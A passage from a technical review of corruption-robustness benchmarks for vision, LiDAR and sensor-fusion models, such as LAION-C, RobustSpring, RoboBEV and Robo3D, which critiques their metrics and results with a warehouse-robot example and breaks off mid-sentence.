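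They therefore designed six distortions that should hardly ever occur on the web, and applied them to 4,368 ImageNet photographs at five levels each, which makes 131,040 test images. To make the test feasible for people, they merged 285 ImageNet categories into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, so a random guess is right 6.25% of the time. They chose the levels to run from nearly perfect accuracy down to chance. At the top level, either people or a mid-sized vision transformer (a ViT-B) could only guess. (Models of this type are also among those tested, and calibrating the levels against them may make their scores look slightly worse than they should.)

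Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, and also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on some of the images. They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw 600 distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds each and had 2 seconds after each picture to click on one of 16 icons, which gave 11,400 answers.

| Accuracy over all five levels | What the distortion does | Average person | Best person | Best model |
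|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with another photograph of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | moves strips sideways and pulls the colour channels apart | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture in short, bent vertical strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
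| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | scatters small pieces of other photographs over it | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The model with the highest average, a large vision transformer called EVA, was right on 67.5% of the images. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet was right on 19.9%. The best person's scores for each distortion averaged 55.2%. EVA's lead over people is a large change from the experiments of 2017 and 2018, in which people were far ahead of networks on damaged pictures.

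The comparison is imprecise on the first three distortions, where people and models are close. Each person seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, so "the best person" is the best of about six people, with 300 answers each. At 58% accuracy, the margin of error on 300 answers is 5.6 points, wider than any of the three gaps. The leads of 18 to 41 points on the other distortions are far too large to be due to chance.

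### Out-of-distribution, or merely hard

Li and colleagues offer two measurements to show that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. One is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of pictures by their features in a trained network, here one from the CLIP family. It summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

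LAION-C is clearly farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is, with a distance of about 70 compared with about 40. But there is no set distance above which a collection counts as out-of-distribution. Part of each distance would remain without any corruption, because ImageNet's photographs show different subjects from web pictures.

The LAION-C paper also measures difficulty. The models all score high and close together on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, while their scores on LAION-C are lower and spread widely. This is weaker evidence that LAION-C's corruptions are unfamiliar to the models, because a picture can be hard for everyone without being unfamiliar, for example when a black square covers all of it.

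To rule out that the distortions had simply destroyed the pictures, Li and colleagues trained a very large vision transformer further on 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched pictures and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. So most of the pictures still contain enough information for a correct answer, and the low scores of ordinary models show a failure to use it. The exceptions are the strongest mosaics, where the retrained model reached 47.7%, and the strongest sticker pictures, where it reached only 14.3%. (For stickers and geometric shapes the paper's averages don't agree with its level-by-level figures, so the size of those two improvements is uncertain.)

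However, the information may not come from the object. At the highest level, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that some models then recognise the category from the bits of background still visible. A warehouse network that did this could label a frame "forklift" because of the charging station behind the stickers, whether or not a forklift was there.

The pattern of mistakes also suggests that models and people work differently. Li and colleagues measured error consistency, which compares how often two observers are right or wrong on the same pictures with what chance would produce:

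$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose a person and a network are each right 60% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the pictures. If they actually agree on 66%, then κ = 0.14/0.48, or 0.29. If they were wrong on exactly the same pictures, κ would be 1. For people and models on LAION-C, κ was at most about 0.45, in the same range as for older networks. Better accuracy has not brought the models' mistakes closer to people's, so an engineer cannot tell by looking at a damaged frame whether the network will classify it correctly.

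LAION-C uses distortions that no robot will encounter, such as turning an image into a mosaic of other photographs. Li and colleagues accept that the distortions are artificial but argue that they have to be, because a model trained on the web has probably met every realistic corruption, so only an unrealistic one can test generalisation. They add that the distortions still test abilities that recognition needs, such as combining the visible parts of a half-hidden object.

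This is a good answer for a researcher who wants to know whether models generalise, but it is less useful to an engineer. If the robot will work in fog, the relevant test is one with fog, whether the network handles fog by generalising or from training on it. LAION-C is relevant to the steam and the flickering lamp, but only if a model that copes with one strange distortion tends to cope with others. The results give some reason to doubt this, since the model that scored 98.6% on the checkerboard, a large CLIP transformer, scored only 52.6% on mosaics and 22.4% on stickers.

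ImageNet-C scores partly carry over to LAION-C. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's τ between the rankings on the two tests was 0.66. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.66 means that both tests order 83% of pairs the same way. That is considerable agreement for two such different sets of images, though Li and colleagues present it as a sign of divergence. The level of accuracy does not carry over, and is much lower on LAION-C for most models.

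LAION-C will also become less useful as a test of new corruptions, because its images are public and could end up in training data. The retraining experiment shows how much a model's score can rise when they do.

### Damage inside the embedding

Many systems now process images with a large, general-purpose pre-trained network called a foundation model. It turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers from which smaller programs derive labels, distances or actions. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how much corruptions change the embedding itself. They tested four CLIP models from OpenAI and two DINO v2 models from Meta with nine corruption types, most of them also in ImageNet-C.

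They propose a measure called DivergenceRadius. For a picture *x*, the program makes several versions *P*(*x*, *k*) at different strengths *k*, including the undamaged original, and finds the smallest ball that contains all their embeddings. The radius of that ball is the score:

$$R(x)=\min_{c}\ \max_{k}\ \big\|f(P(x,k))-c\big\|_2$$

Every embedding has length 1, so the radius lies between 0 (the corruption changes nothing) and 1. Under defocus blur, the DINO v2 model ViT-L/14 had an average radius of 0.146, which means an angle of about 17 degrees between two embeddings if only those two touch the ball, at opposite ends. The CLIP model with the same architecture and size averaged 0.108. Under JPEG compression, DINO v2 had the smaller radius, 0.038 compared with 0.084 for CLIP, so neither way of training was more stable under every corruption. Larger models were less stable than smaller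 ones in the CLIP family and more stable in the DINO v2 family.

Liu and colleagues also measured the ImageNet accuracy of two of the models. The CLIP model chose the category whose written name had the embedding closest to the image's, and the DINO v2 model had a small trained classifier on top.

| Accuracy on ImageNet | CLIP ViT-L/14 | DINO v2 ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 68.4% | 86.6% |
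| Fog | −2.4 points | −0.5 points |
| Gaussian noise | −2.4 points | −0.9 points |
| JPEG compression | −3.3 points | −2.0 points |
| Frost | −7.0 points | −3.0 points |
| Defocus blur | −8.3 points | −4.4 points |
| Glass blur | −9.4 points | −3.7 points |

The paper calls the models generally non-robust, which seems harsh for the DINO v2 model, since it lost at most 4.4 points. ResNet-50 lost 37 points on average in the first ImageNet-C results, though the two figures are only loosely comparable because the corruption strengths differ.

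Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew, and a line fitted to half of the pictures predicted accuracy well on the other half. The radius could be useful because it needs no labels. The robot's engineer could add blur to unlabelled frames from the warehouse and see where the embeddings move most. Like flip probability, however, the radius would be a perfect 0 even for a model that gave every picture the same embedding. It also can't reveal the effect of a corruption that the engineer hasn't thought of simulating.

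Liu and colleagues then retrained the CLIP model on 20,000 pictures to bring the embeddings of each picture and its JPEG-compressed copies closer together. The method worked and left accuracy on clean pictures almost unchanged. The 2021 augmentation results suggest that it would not help as much with corruptions that look nothing like compression.

CLIP dates from 2021, DINO v2 from 2023, and the newest models in the LAION-C tests from 2024. Saxena and colleagues tested more recent vision-language models in 2026. The Qwen models among them lost far less accuracy under strong JPEG compression than under mild glass blur, which shuffles pixels. They may have seen many more compressed pictures in training, since such pictures are very common on the web and pictures with shuffled pixels are rare. This explanation is a guess, because Saxena and colleagues did not examine the training data.

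### The dispute over natural shifts

All the corruptions discussed so far are computer-generated. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether robustness to such corruptions also helps models classify unmodified photographs from a different source. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One set of unmodified photographs was ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by nearly the same procedure as the original. Models do worse on it than on the original, although people find the two about equally easy.

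A more accurate model usually does better on both sets, so Taori and colleagues first removed the effect of general accuracy. From 78 ordinary models they estimated β, the accuracy on the shifted set that one would expect from a given accuracy on the standard set. (They fitted a straight line after rescaling both accuracies with the logit function, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).) Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

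$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

If ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the standard set get 70% on the shifted one, a model that gets 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points. This measure has a similar aim to relative mCE, but it compares a model with others of the same standard accuracy instead of with AlexNet. Because a method can raise effective robustness while making a model worse on both sets, Taori and colleagues also required it to improve accuracy on the shifted set.

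On ImageNetV2, the linear fit for ordinary models was almost perfect, and most training methods meant to increase robustness left models on the line. The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The main exceptions among accurate models had trained on far more data, but they gained only 1 to 2 points, and another network trained on 300 million pictures gained nothing.

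Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *The Many Faces of Robustness* and collected new images to support their view. Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A third collection shows shopfronts photographed in different countries and years and with different cameras, and a fourth shows clothes seen from different angles or partly hidden.

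Every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C (larger models, self-attention layers, augmentation and training on more data) also helped on the blurry photographs. The results on the other collections were mixed:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-R | Error on shopfronts in France | Score on altered views of clothes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 56.7% | 55.1 |
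| Speckle noise | 62.1% | 57.4% | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 58.5% | 59.3% | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 58.9% | 55.4% | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8% | 59.1% | 56.3 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on ImageNet-R to 53.2% and barely changed the error on ordinary photographs of the same categories. For shopfronts, the error on familiar North American pictures was 27.2%, and no method did much to reduce the added error on pictures from France. The small gains on clothes in unfamiliar views mostly matched the gains in familiar views.

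Hendrycks and colleagues go too far in describing their results as a resounding validation of synthetic tests, because the only direct comparison between simulated and real corruptions involves blur and 1,000 pictures. Larger models also do better on clean photographs, so their success on blurry ones doesn't show effective robustness in the sense of Taori and colleagues. The ImageNet-R result is stronger evidence, since the clean error hardly changed. Taori and colleagues checked it themselves and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix. This one clear exception is compatible with their earlier claim that existing methods bring little or no consistent benefit on natural shifts.

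The two groups mostly tested different things. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary, undamaged photographs, so a weak correlation with ImageNet-C shows that corruption robustness doesn't protect a model from every change of data, but it doesn't show whether simulated blur predicts real blur. The correlation may also be low partly because the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. They were about 2 points at most among accurate models, and chance alone can change a model's accuracy on its 10,000 pictures by almost a point.

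Mintun and colleagues suggest that their look-alike principle could explain the conflict, and the table is consistent with this. Paintings differ from photographs in texture, which style transfer and DeepAugment also alter. French shopfronts differ from American ones in architecture, and no filter applied to a photo of an American shopfront can reproduce that difference. Likewise, training on blurred images may help the robot when its lens is out of focus but not when the warehouse switches to a new kind of pallet.

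### Simulated and real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared simulated and real weather type by type. They used semantic segmentation models, which assign a category such as road, car or person to every pixel. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They tested each model on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity level 3, and on ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog.

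| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 types | all of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

Simulated snow doesn't look like real snow to people, but it predicts which models do well in real snow. Simulated fog predicts little about how models do in real fog, and overlaying pictures of frost on the scene predicts it better. A plausible reason is that the simulated fog doesn't thicken with distance, and distances vary widely in a street scene. The poor result for night is unsurprising because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter rather than darker.

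Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that researchers don't need to photograph bad conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats this conclusion, and *DispBench* (2025) assumes that the same relationship holds for a different task, without testing it there. The data don't support claims this strong, because the correlations use plain performance, which includes the general quality of the models that Taori and colleagues removed. A better segmentation model will tend to do better on both simulated and real damage. General quality can't be the whole explanation, or fog would have correlated well too, but these figures don't show how much of the 0.759 correlation would remain without it.

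A correlation across models also describes their order, but an engineer needs to know the error. The correlation could still be 0.867 if every model lost 5 points in simulated snow and 30 in real snow. The order can also change with the strength of the corruption. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found this when it compared models at seven strengths of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, so the results at level 3 may not apply to light or heavy damage.

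*CNS-Bench* also reports that further training a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of ordinary photographs and synthetic pictures with gradually changing conditions improved its performance on a real shifted dataset, with no significant loss on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Training on simulated pictures can therefore help a model in real conditions, even where its score on simulated pictures would be a poor predictor of its real performance.

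For a robot in a known building, the engineer can check the forecast directly. Five hundred labelled frames, taken at separate moments in the real cold store with frost on the lens, are enough to measure the network's accuracy to within about 4.4 percentage points. If the network does much worse on them than on simulated frost of similar thickness, the engineer should distrust the simulated results for that camera, including those for conditions too rare or dangerous to photograph.

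## Corruption tests for driving, depth and other sensors

Suppose the warehouse robot gets a second front camera and a LiDAR scanner, which measures distances with laser pulses. Its perception component now has to report each person's position and speed. The engineer can no longer mark each frame as right or wrong, because the component may find only two of three people, or place one of them half a metre too far left. More can also go wrong with the input. A camera can fail, the scanner can lose some of its beams, and a knock can turn a camera so that its picture no longer lines up with the scan.

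### Object detection in 2019

Testers decide whether a detector's box around an object is good enough by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes measure 10 by 10 pixels and the detector's box is 2 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. Average precision (AP) is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 100.

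Michaelis and colleagues applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types, at all five severity levels, to two collections of everyday photographs (PASCAL VOC and COCO) and one of street scenes (Cityscapes). The results below are for Faster R-CNN, a common detector at the time, built on a ResNet-50.

| | IoU needed | Clean AP | AP on damaged pictures | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 0.5 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
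| COCO | average over 0.5 to 0.95 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes | average over 0.5 to 0.95 | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects. The PASCAL VOC figure is not quite comparable with the other two, because a box slightly misplaced because of blur does not lower the score at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but lowers it a lot at 0.9.

A detector's backbone turns the picture into features, and its head turns the features into boxes. On COCO, a much larger backbone raised AP by 5.0 points on clean pictures and 5.2 on damaged ones. A more elaborate head (Cascade R-CNN) raised AP by 4.1 points on clean pictures but only 1.9 on damaged ones; a better head cannot recover an object that the features have lost.

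The researchers also repainted the training pictures in the styles of random paintings so that detectors would rely less on texture. They trained one detector only on the repainted pictures and another on both the originals and the repainted ones.

| AP on street scenes | Clean | 15 corruption types | Thin fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.4 | 12.2 | 30.2 | 18.7 |
| Repainted pictures only | 28.5 | 14.7 | 26.2 | 22.5 |
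| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 32.2 | 26.2 |

The fog columns come from Foggy Cityscapes, a separate collection with simulated fog that thickens with distance. Training on both versions barely lowered scores on clean street scenes and raised them on every kind of corruption. On real photographs from a driving collection, the gains were much smaller than the simulated corruptions suggested. A detector with ordinary training on daytime pictures scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. Training on both versions raised the night score to only 22.5 and the snow score from 23.6 to 24.2. Rain hardly affected either detector, but many of the "rainy" pictures show only a wet road.

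### Several cameras around a car

A self-driving car often has cameras facing in all directions, and a bird's-eye-view model combines their pictures into an overhead map of the surroundings. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents RoboBEV, a test of 33 such models. The test uses nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded with six cameras and a LiDAR scanner. Eight types of corruption, each at three levels of severity, produce 866,736 corrupted pictures.

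Two of the eight types make sense only with several cameras or a video. "Camera crash" removes two, four or five of the six cameras, depending on the level. "Frame lost" removes each picture with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6, so on average both remove the same number of pictures. The table shows the share of the clean score that some of the camera-only detectors kept.

| | Camera crash | Frame lost | Dark | Fog | Snow |
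|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 68% | 62% | 66% | 93% | 45% |
| BEVFormer (base) | 61% | 58% | 49% | 79% | 36% |
| Sparse4D | 53% | 48% | 46% | 71% | 42% |
| BEVerse (tiny version) | 68% | 65% | 13% | 60% | 14% |
| SOLOFusion (fusion) | 71% | 64% | 49% | 83% | 26% |

Random losses did more harm than camera failures for all 22 detectors in the published results. The hardest level may explain part of the difference. At that level, each picture has a 5/6 chance of being lost, so if losses are independent, all six are missing about a third of the time (5/6 to the sixth power). The hardest camera failure disables five cameras but always leaves one working. A tester who simulates only camera failures would therefore underestimate the harm from an unreliable cable.

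Sparse4D scores 0.544 on clean pictures and DETR3D scores 0.422, but both average about 0.299 on damaged ones. Xie and colleagues found that detectors with higher clean scores generally also scored higher on damaged pictures, but did not reliably keep a larger share of their clean score.

### Corruptions of LiDAR scans

A LiDAR scanner sends out laser pulses and times their return. Each return becomes a point with three coordinates and an intensity, and all the points from one sweep form a point cloud. *Robo3D* damages point clouds from KITTI, SemanticKITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open, four sets of driving data, with eight corruption types at three levels. Six of the types are:

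| Corruption type | Typical cause | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing beams | dust or insects on the scanner | removes all points of some randomly chosen beams |
| Crosstalk | pulses from another car's scanner | moves a random share of the points a long way |
| Incomplete echo | dark paint reflects too little light | removes a share of the points on vehicles |
| Motion blur | bumps and sharp turns | moves every point by a small random amount |
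| Wet ground | water weakens the reflection | removes ground points with too weak a signal |
| Cross-sensor | a scanner with fewer beams | removes whole beams and some of the remaining points |

The other two are snow and fog, which affects a scanner differently from a camera. If *p* is the intensity of a return in clear air from an object at distance *R*, then in fog it is

$$p_{\text{hard}}=p\,e^{-2\alpha R}$$

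where α stands for the density of the fog. The 2 is there because the pulse crosses the fog twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. At α = 0.05 per metre and a distance of 20 metres, 14% of the signal remains, compared with 37% of the light that travels one way to a camera. The fog also reflects some of the pulse itself. If this reflection is stronger than the one from the object, the simulation moves the point to a place in the fog where there is nothing solid.

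With an incomplete echo, the correct box stays where it was, because the dark car is still on the road even if the scan records few points on it. *Robo3D* simulates motion more crudely. It moves each point independently, which resembles vibration more than travel. A car driving at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres during a 0.1-second sweep, and this displaces neighbouring points together.

Results for one corruption type can differ greatly between datasets. The models below assign a category to every point. Their scores are corruption errors, with the MinkUNet model as the baseline.

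| Corruption error | Motion blur, SemanticKITTI | Motion blur, nuScenes | Crosstalk, SemanticKITTI | Crosstalk, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFNet | 62% | 153% | 199% | 45% |
| CENet | 71% | 157% | 131% | 53% |
| Cylinder3D | 62% | 165% | 111% | 74% |
| 2DPASS | 63% | 143% | 172% | 89% |

On SemanticKITTI, all four models beat the baseline, MinkUNet, under motion blur and lose to it under crosstalk. On nuScenes, the results are reversed. Much of the change probably comes from the baseline, because four different models all reverse in the same way. MinkUNet seems to be unusually weak under motion blur on SemanticKITTI and under crosstalk on nuScenes. *Robo3D* instead attributes such differences to the scanners, since nuScenes has sparser scans. The published ratios alone do not show how much each model's own error changed.

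A design choice that helps with one corruption can hurt with another. Many LiDAR models divide space into small cubes, called voxels, and process all the points in a voxel together. If the voxels are 20 centimetres wide, a random shift of 2 centimetres leaves most points in the same voxel, but with 5-centimetre voxels many points move into a different one. In *Robo3D*'s tests of the baseline that labels points, larger voxels therefore helped against motion blur, while smaller ones helped against fog, snow and crosstalk, which produce stray points far from any surface.

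Training on mixtures of different scans helped much more than adjusting the voxels. It reduced the baseline's mean corruption error on SemanticKITTI from 100% to 86.0% and raised its clean score from 62.8 to 69.2. Randomly varying the voxel size and training on thinned-out scans reduced the error further, to 83.2%, but lowered the clean score by 1.1 points.

### When one of two sensors fails

Cameras show colour and fine detail, and LiDAR gives accurate distances. Xie and colleagues tested whether BEVFusion, a fusion model that uses both, can fall back on the cameras if the LiDAR fails.

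| Version of BEVFusion | Working input | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both sensors | both | 0.685 | 0.714 |
| Trained on both sensors | LiDAR, with black camera pictures | 0.625 | 0.680 |
| Trained on both sensors | cameras, with LiDAR points only in front | 0.079 | 0.334 |
| Trained on cameras | cameras | 0.356 | 0.412 |
| Trained on LiDAR | LiDAR | 0.647 | 0.693 |

With all cameras working but only a quarter of the LiDAR's field of view, BEVFusion found far fewer objects than the version trained on cameras alone. It had learned to depend on the LiDAR points, and good camera pictures could not replace them. Another fusion model, TransFusion, lost 95% of its mAP (the average precision over all object categories, on a scale from 0 to 1) when only the front points remained. With no LiDAR points at all, every fusion model in the test scored zero.

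The nuScenes detection score (NDS), on which RoboBEV's summary scores rest, makes the loss look smaller than it is. It combines the mAP with five average errors $e_i$, in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked:

$$\mathrm{NDS}=\frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\mathrm{mAP}+\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,e_i)\big)\Big]$$

The errors in NDS count only for objects the model detects. With most of the LiDAR missing, BEVFusion lost 88% of its mAP but only 53% of its NDS, because its estimates for the few objects it detected were still fairly accurate. For a robot that must not hit anyone, mAP is more informative than NDS, and the share of people missed would be better still.

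The collapse depends on how a model handles its two inputs. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports an mAP of 0.35 for UniBEV, another fusion model, with cameras only. Damaged pictures can also be as useless to a fusion model as black ones. In simulated darkness, BEVFusion scored an NDS of 0.679, about the same as with black pictures and lower than the version trained on LiDAR alone.

Xie and colleagues damaged only the camera inputs in these tests of fusion models, so they left out fog and snow, which would also disturb the LiDAR. A proper fog test would have to add the same fog to both the camera images and the LiDAR scans.

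Results from different fusion benchmarks are hard to combine. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) notes that the benchmarks differ in their corruption programs, severity levels, model versions and scoring software, so it bases its conclusions only on its own model runs. The name nuScenes-C is also ambiguous, since it refers to both RoboBEV's damaged pictures and *Robo3D*'s damaged scans.

### Misaligned sensors

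To combine a LiDAR point with a picture, a fusion model must find the pixel that shows that point. This requires the rotation and shift between the two sensors, together called the extrinsic calibration. If a knock turns the camera by one degree, the picture and the scan are misaligned by about half a metre at objects 30 metres away. Neither sensor's own data is corrupted, so a test that damages pictures or scans separately would miss the problem.

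*Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) includes misalignment among its eight corruption types. In an example from *UP-Fuse* (2026), calibration drift caused the fusion model IAL to merge two trucks into one and label the tops of vehicles as background.

A program could try to realign the sensors while the car drives, using edges that appear in both the camera image and the lidar scan. Ma and Yan (2026), in *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, tested such corrections by adding artificial misalignment to recorded drives. For severe misalignment, a method that uses several frames reduced the rotation error by 2.52 degrees but increased the position error by 17.7 centimetres. The single-frame method did harm when the misalignment was mild. When there was no misalignment, a correction moved the calibration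 away from the true values. In a final test on 15 drives, always applying the correction made the car's estimated path less accurate. Any test of a repair method should include undamaged input, since most of a robot's frames need no repair.

### Rain that agrees between frames and cameras

The robot's two front cameras can measure distance because a near object appears at different places in the two pictures. The difference in pixels is the disparity *d*, and the distance is

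$$Z=\frac{f\,B}{d}$$

where *B* is the distance between the cameras and *f* the focal length in pixels. With *B* = 0.1 metres and *f* = 1,000 pixels, a raindrop 2 metres away has a disparity of 50 pixels and a pallet 20 metres away has one of 5. If a corruption program pastes the drop at the same place in both pictures, its disparity is 0, as if it were infinitely far away. If the program chooses the places at random, the drop in one picture has no partner in the other. Both versions test the robot on rain that cannot exist.

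Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025), in *RobustSpring*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, built a test that avoids this. It covers stereo (estimating disparity), optical flow (estimating how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next) and scene flow (estimating motion in three dimensions). They applied 20 corruption types to 1,000 pairs of frames from Spring, a collection of computer-generated films, and gave 16 of the types at least one of three kinds of consistency:

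- In time, the damage develops smoothly from frame to frame, so frost stays on the lens.
- In stereo, both cameras undergo the same change, such as the same loss of contrast.
- In depth, snow, rain and fog belong to the three-dimensional scene. Each flake follows a path through space, and the program draws it where each camera would see it.

Consistency does not always mean that the two pictures are damaged alike. Frost forms separately on each lens and so differs between left and right, while sensor noise is new in every picture. For fog, the program mixes each pixel *I* with the sky's brightness *l*, according to the distance *D*:

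$$\hat I = I\,e^{-D\ln(20)/d_m}+l\left(1-e^{-D\ln(20)/d_m}\right)$$

At the visibility range $d_m$, one twentieth of the object's light remains. This fog hides distant objects first, unlike the flat fog in ImageNet-C.

The benchmark uses only one severity level per corruption type because, even with one level, a scene-flow model produces 2.1 terabytes of raw output across the 20 types. To make uploads practical, the benchmark keeps 0.05% of that output, a sample that gave almost exactly the same scores as the full data.

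### Measuring stability without correct answers

The score in *RobustSpring* compares a model's estimate for the damaged pictures with its own estimate for the clean ones. For optical flow, it is the average distance between the two estimates, in pixels:

$$R=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\big\|f_i(I)-f_i(I^c)\big\|$$

Here Ω is the set of pixels, and $f_i(I)$ and $f_i(I^c)$ are the estimated movements of pixel *i* in the clean and the damaged frames. If a model estimates a movement of (10, 0) for a pixel on clean frames and (7, 4) on damaged ones, that pixel adds 5 to the sum, even if the true movement is (7, 4) and the damage corrected the model's mistake. Like flip probability, the score measures steadiness rather than accuracy, so Oei and colleagues publish it next to the ordinary accuracy.

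They had good reason to leave out the correct answers. Elastic transform bends the image, which changes the true movement, and rain adds moving objects. If a falling drop half covers a pixel, any choice of correct answer for that pixel is arbitrary.

The score is based on the change in the output divided by the change in the input. Oei and colleagues omit the division because they set all the corruptions to a similar strength by SSIM, the measure of local structure. But the ratio measures the input change in pixel values, which differs widely between corruptions. The brightness corruption adds 0.39 to every pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas Gaussian noise typically changes a pixel by about 0.115. With the division, noise would look more than three times as harmful relative to brightness as it does now. Omitting it does not affect comparisons between models on the same corruption.

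SSIM is also a poor predictor of how much a corruption harms performance. In the 2019 detection study, the correlation between a corruption's SSIM and the share of its performance that Faster R-CNN kept was only 0.48. Corruptions that changed pixel values more tended to do less harm. Impulse noise, for example, changes only a few pixels but is very damaging.

### Results for optical flow and stereo

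The table shows how far the estimates of four optical-flow models moved, in pixels.

| | SEA-RAFT | GMFlow | RAFT | FlowNet2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Defocus blur | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.5 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| JPEG compression | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Fog | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Snow | 8.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 39.8 |
| Rain | 16.7 | 8.6 | 42.4 | 63.7 |
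| Average of all 20 types | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Median of all 20 types | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

Rain and snow cause most of the harm, while changes of colour have little effect. Rain and snow account for about three quarters of FlowNet2's average, which ranks eighth among the nine models. FlowNet2 ranks third by median and is the most stable of the nine under noise, so an engineer whose robot works indoors could reasonably choose it over GMFlow, even though GMFlow has the better average.

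SEA-RAFT ranks first on both measures, but the comparison may not be fair. According to the main text, none of the models had extra training on Spring, yet the appendix lists a Spring version for SEA-RAFT.

Rain changes about 90% of the pixels, but when Oei and colleagues excluded all of these pixels from the calculation, the scores changed by at most 5%. The models therefore don't just track the drops. They also estimate the wrong movement for the background between them, which is more dangerous for a robot than tracking the drops correctly.

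The stereo models reacted differently, and noise was often the most damaging corruption. For a version of LEAStereo trained on synthetic scenes, Gaussian noise changed the estimated disparity by 81 pixels on average, compared with 2 for defocus blur. Stereo depends on finding the same small patch in both images, and noise added independently to each image makes the two patches differ.

To check their results against real data, Oei and colleagues took the noisiest tenth of the pictures in KITTI, a dataset of real street scenes. These pictures have no clean versions, so the researchers compared each optical-flow model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the rest. Except for FlowFormer, the models that were relatively steady under simulated noise also performed relatively well under real noise.

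Oei and colleagues conclude that their results translate to real-world performance, but this test is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The noisiest tenth contains only 20 pictures, and ten of those are numbered consecutively, so those ten may show much the same street. The estimated noise in these 20 pictures is between 2.4 and 3.5, apparently in grey levels, whereas the simulated Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 29 grey levels. The test also doesn't cover rain and snow, which largely determine the average score.

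### Faulty sensors in industry

Industrial sensors fail in ways that have no counterpart in photographs, such as slowly drifting or sticking at one value, as a thermometer might. MuViS-C, the virtual-sensing benchmark of Brandt and colleagues, covers ten such faults. Its nine datasets include data on air quality, a battery's charge, a chemical plant, racing cars and heart rate measured at the wrist. A model makes each estimate from a short series of readings from several sensors.

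The program first rescales each sensor's readings to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that one severity scale fits thermometers and accelerometers alike. For a fault of severity *s*, between 0 and 1, it then changes the reading $x_t$ at step *t* of a series of *T* steps. Three of the faults are:

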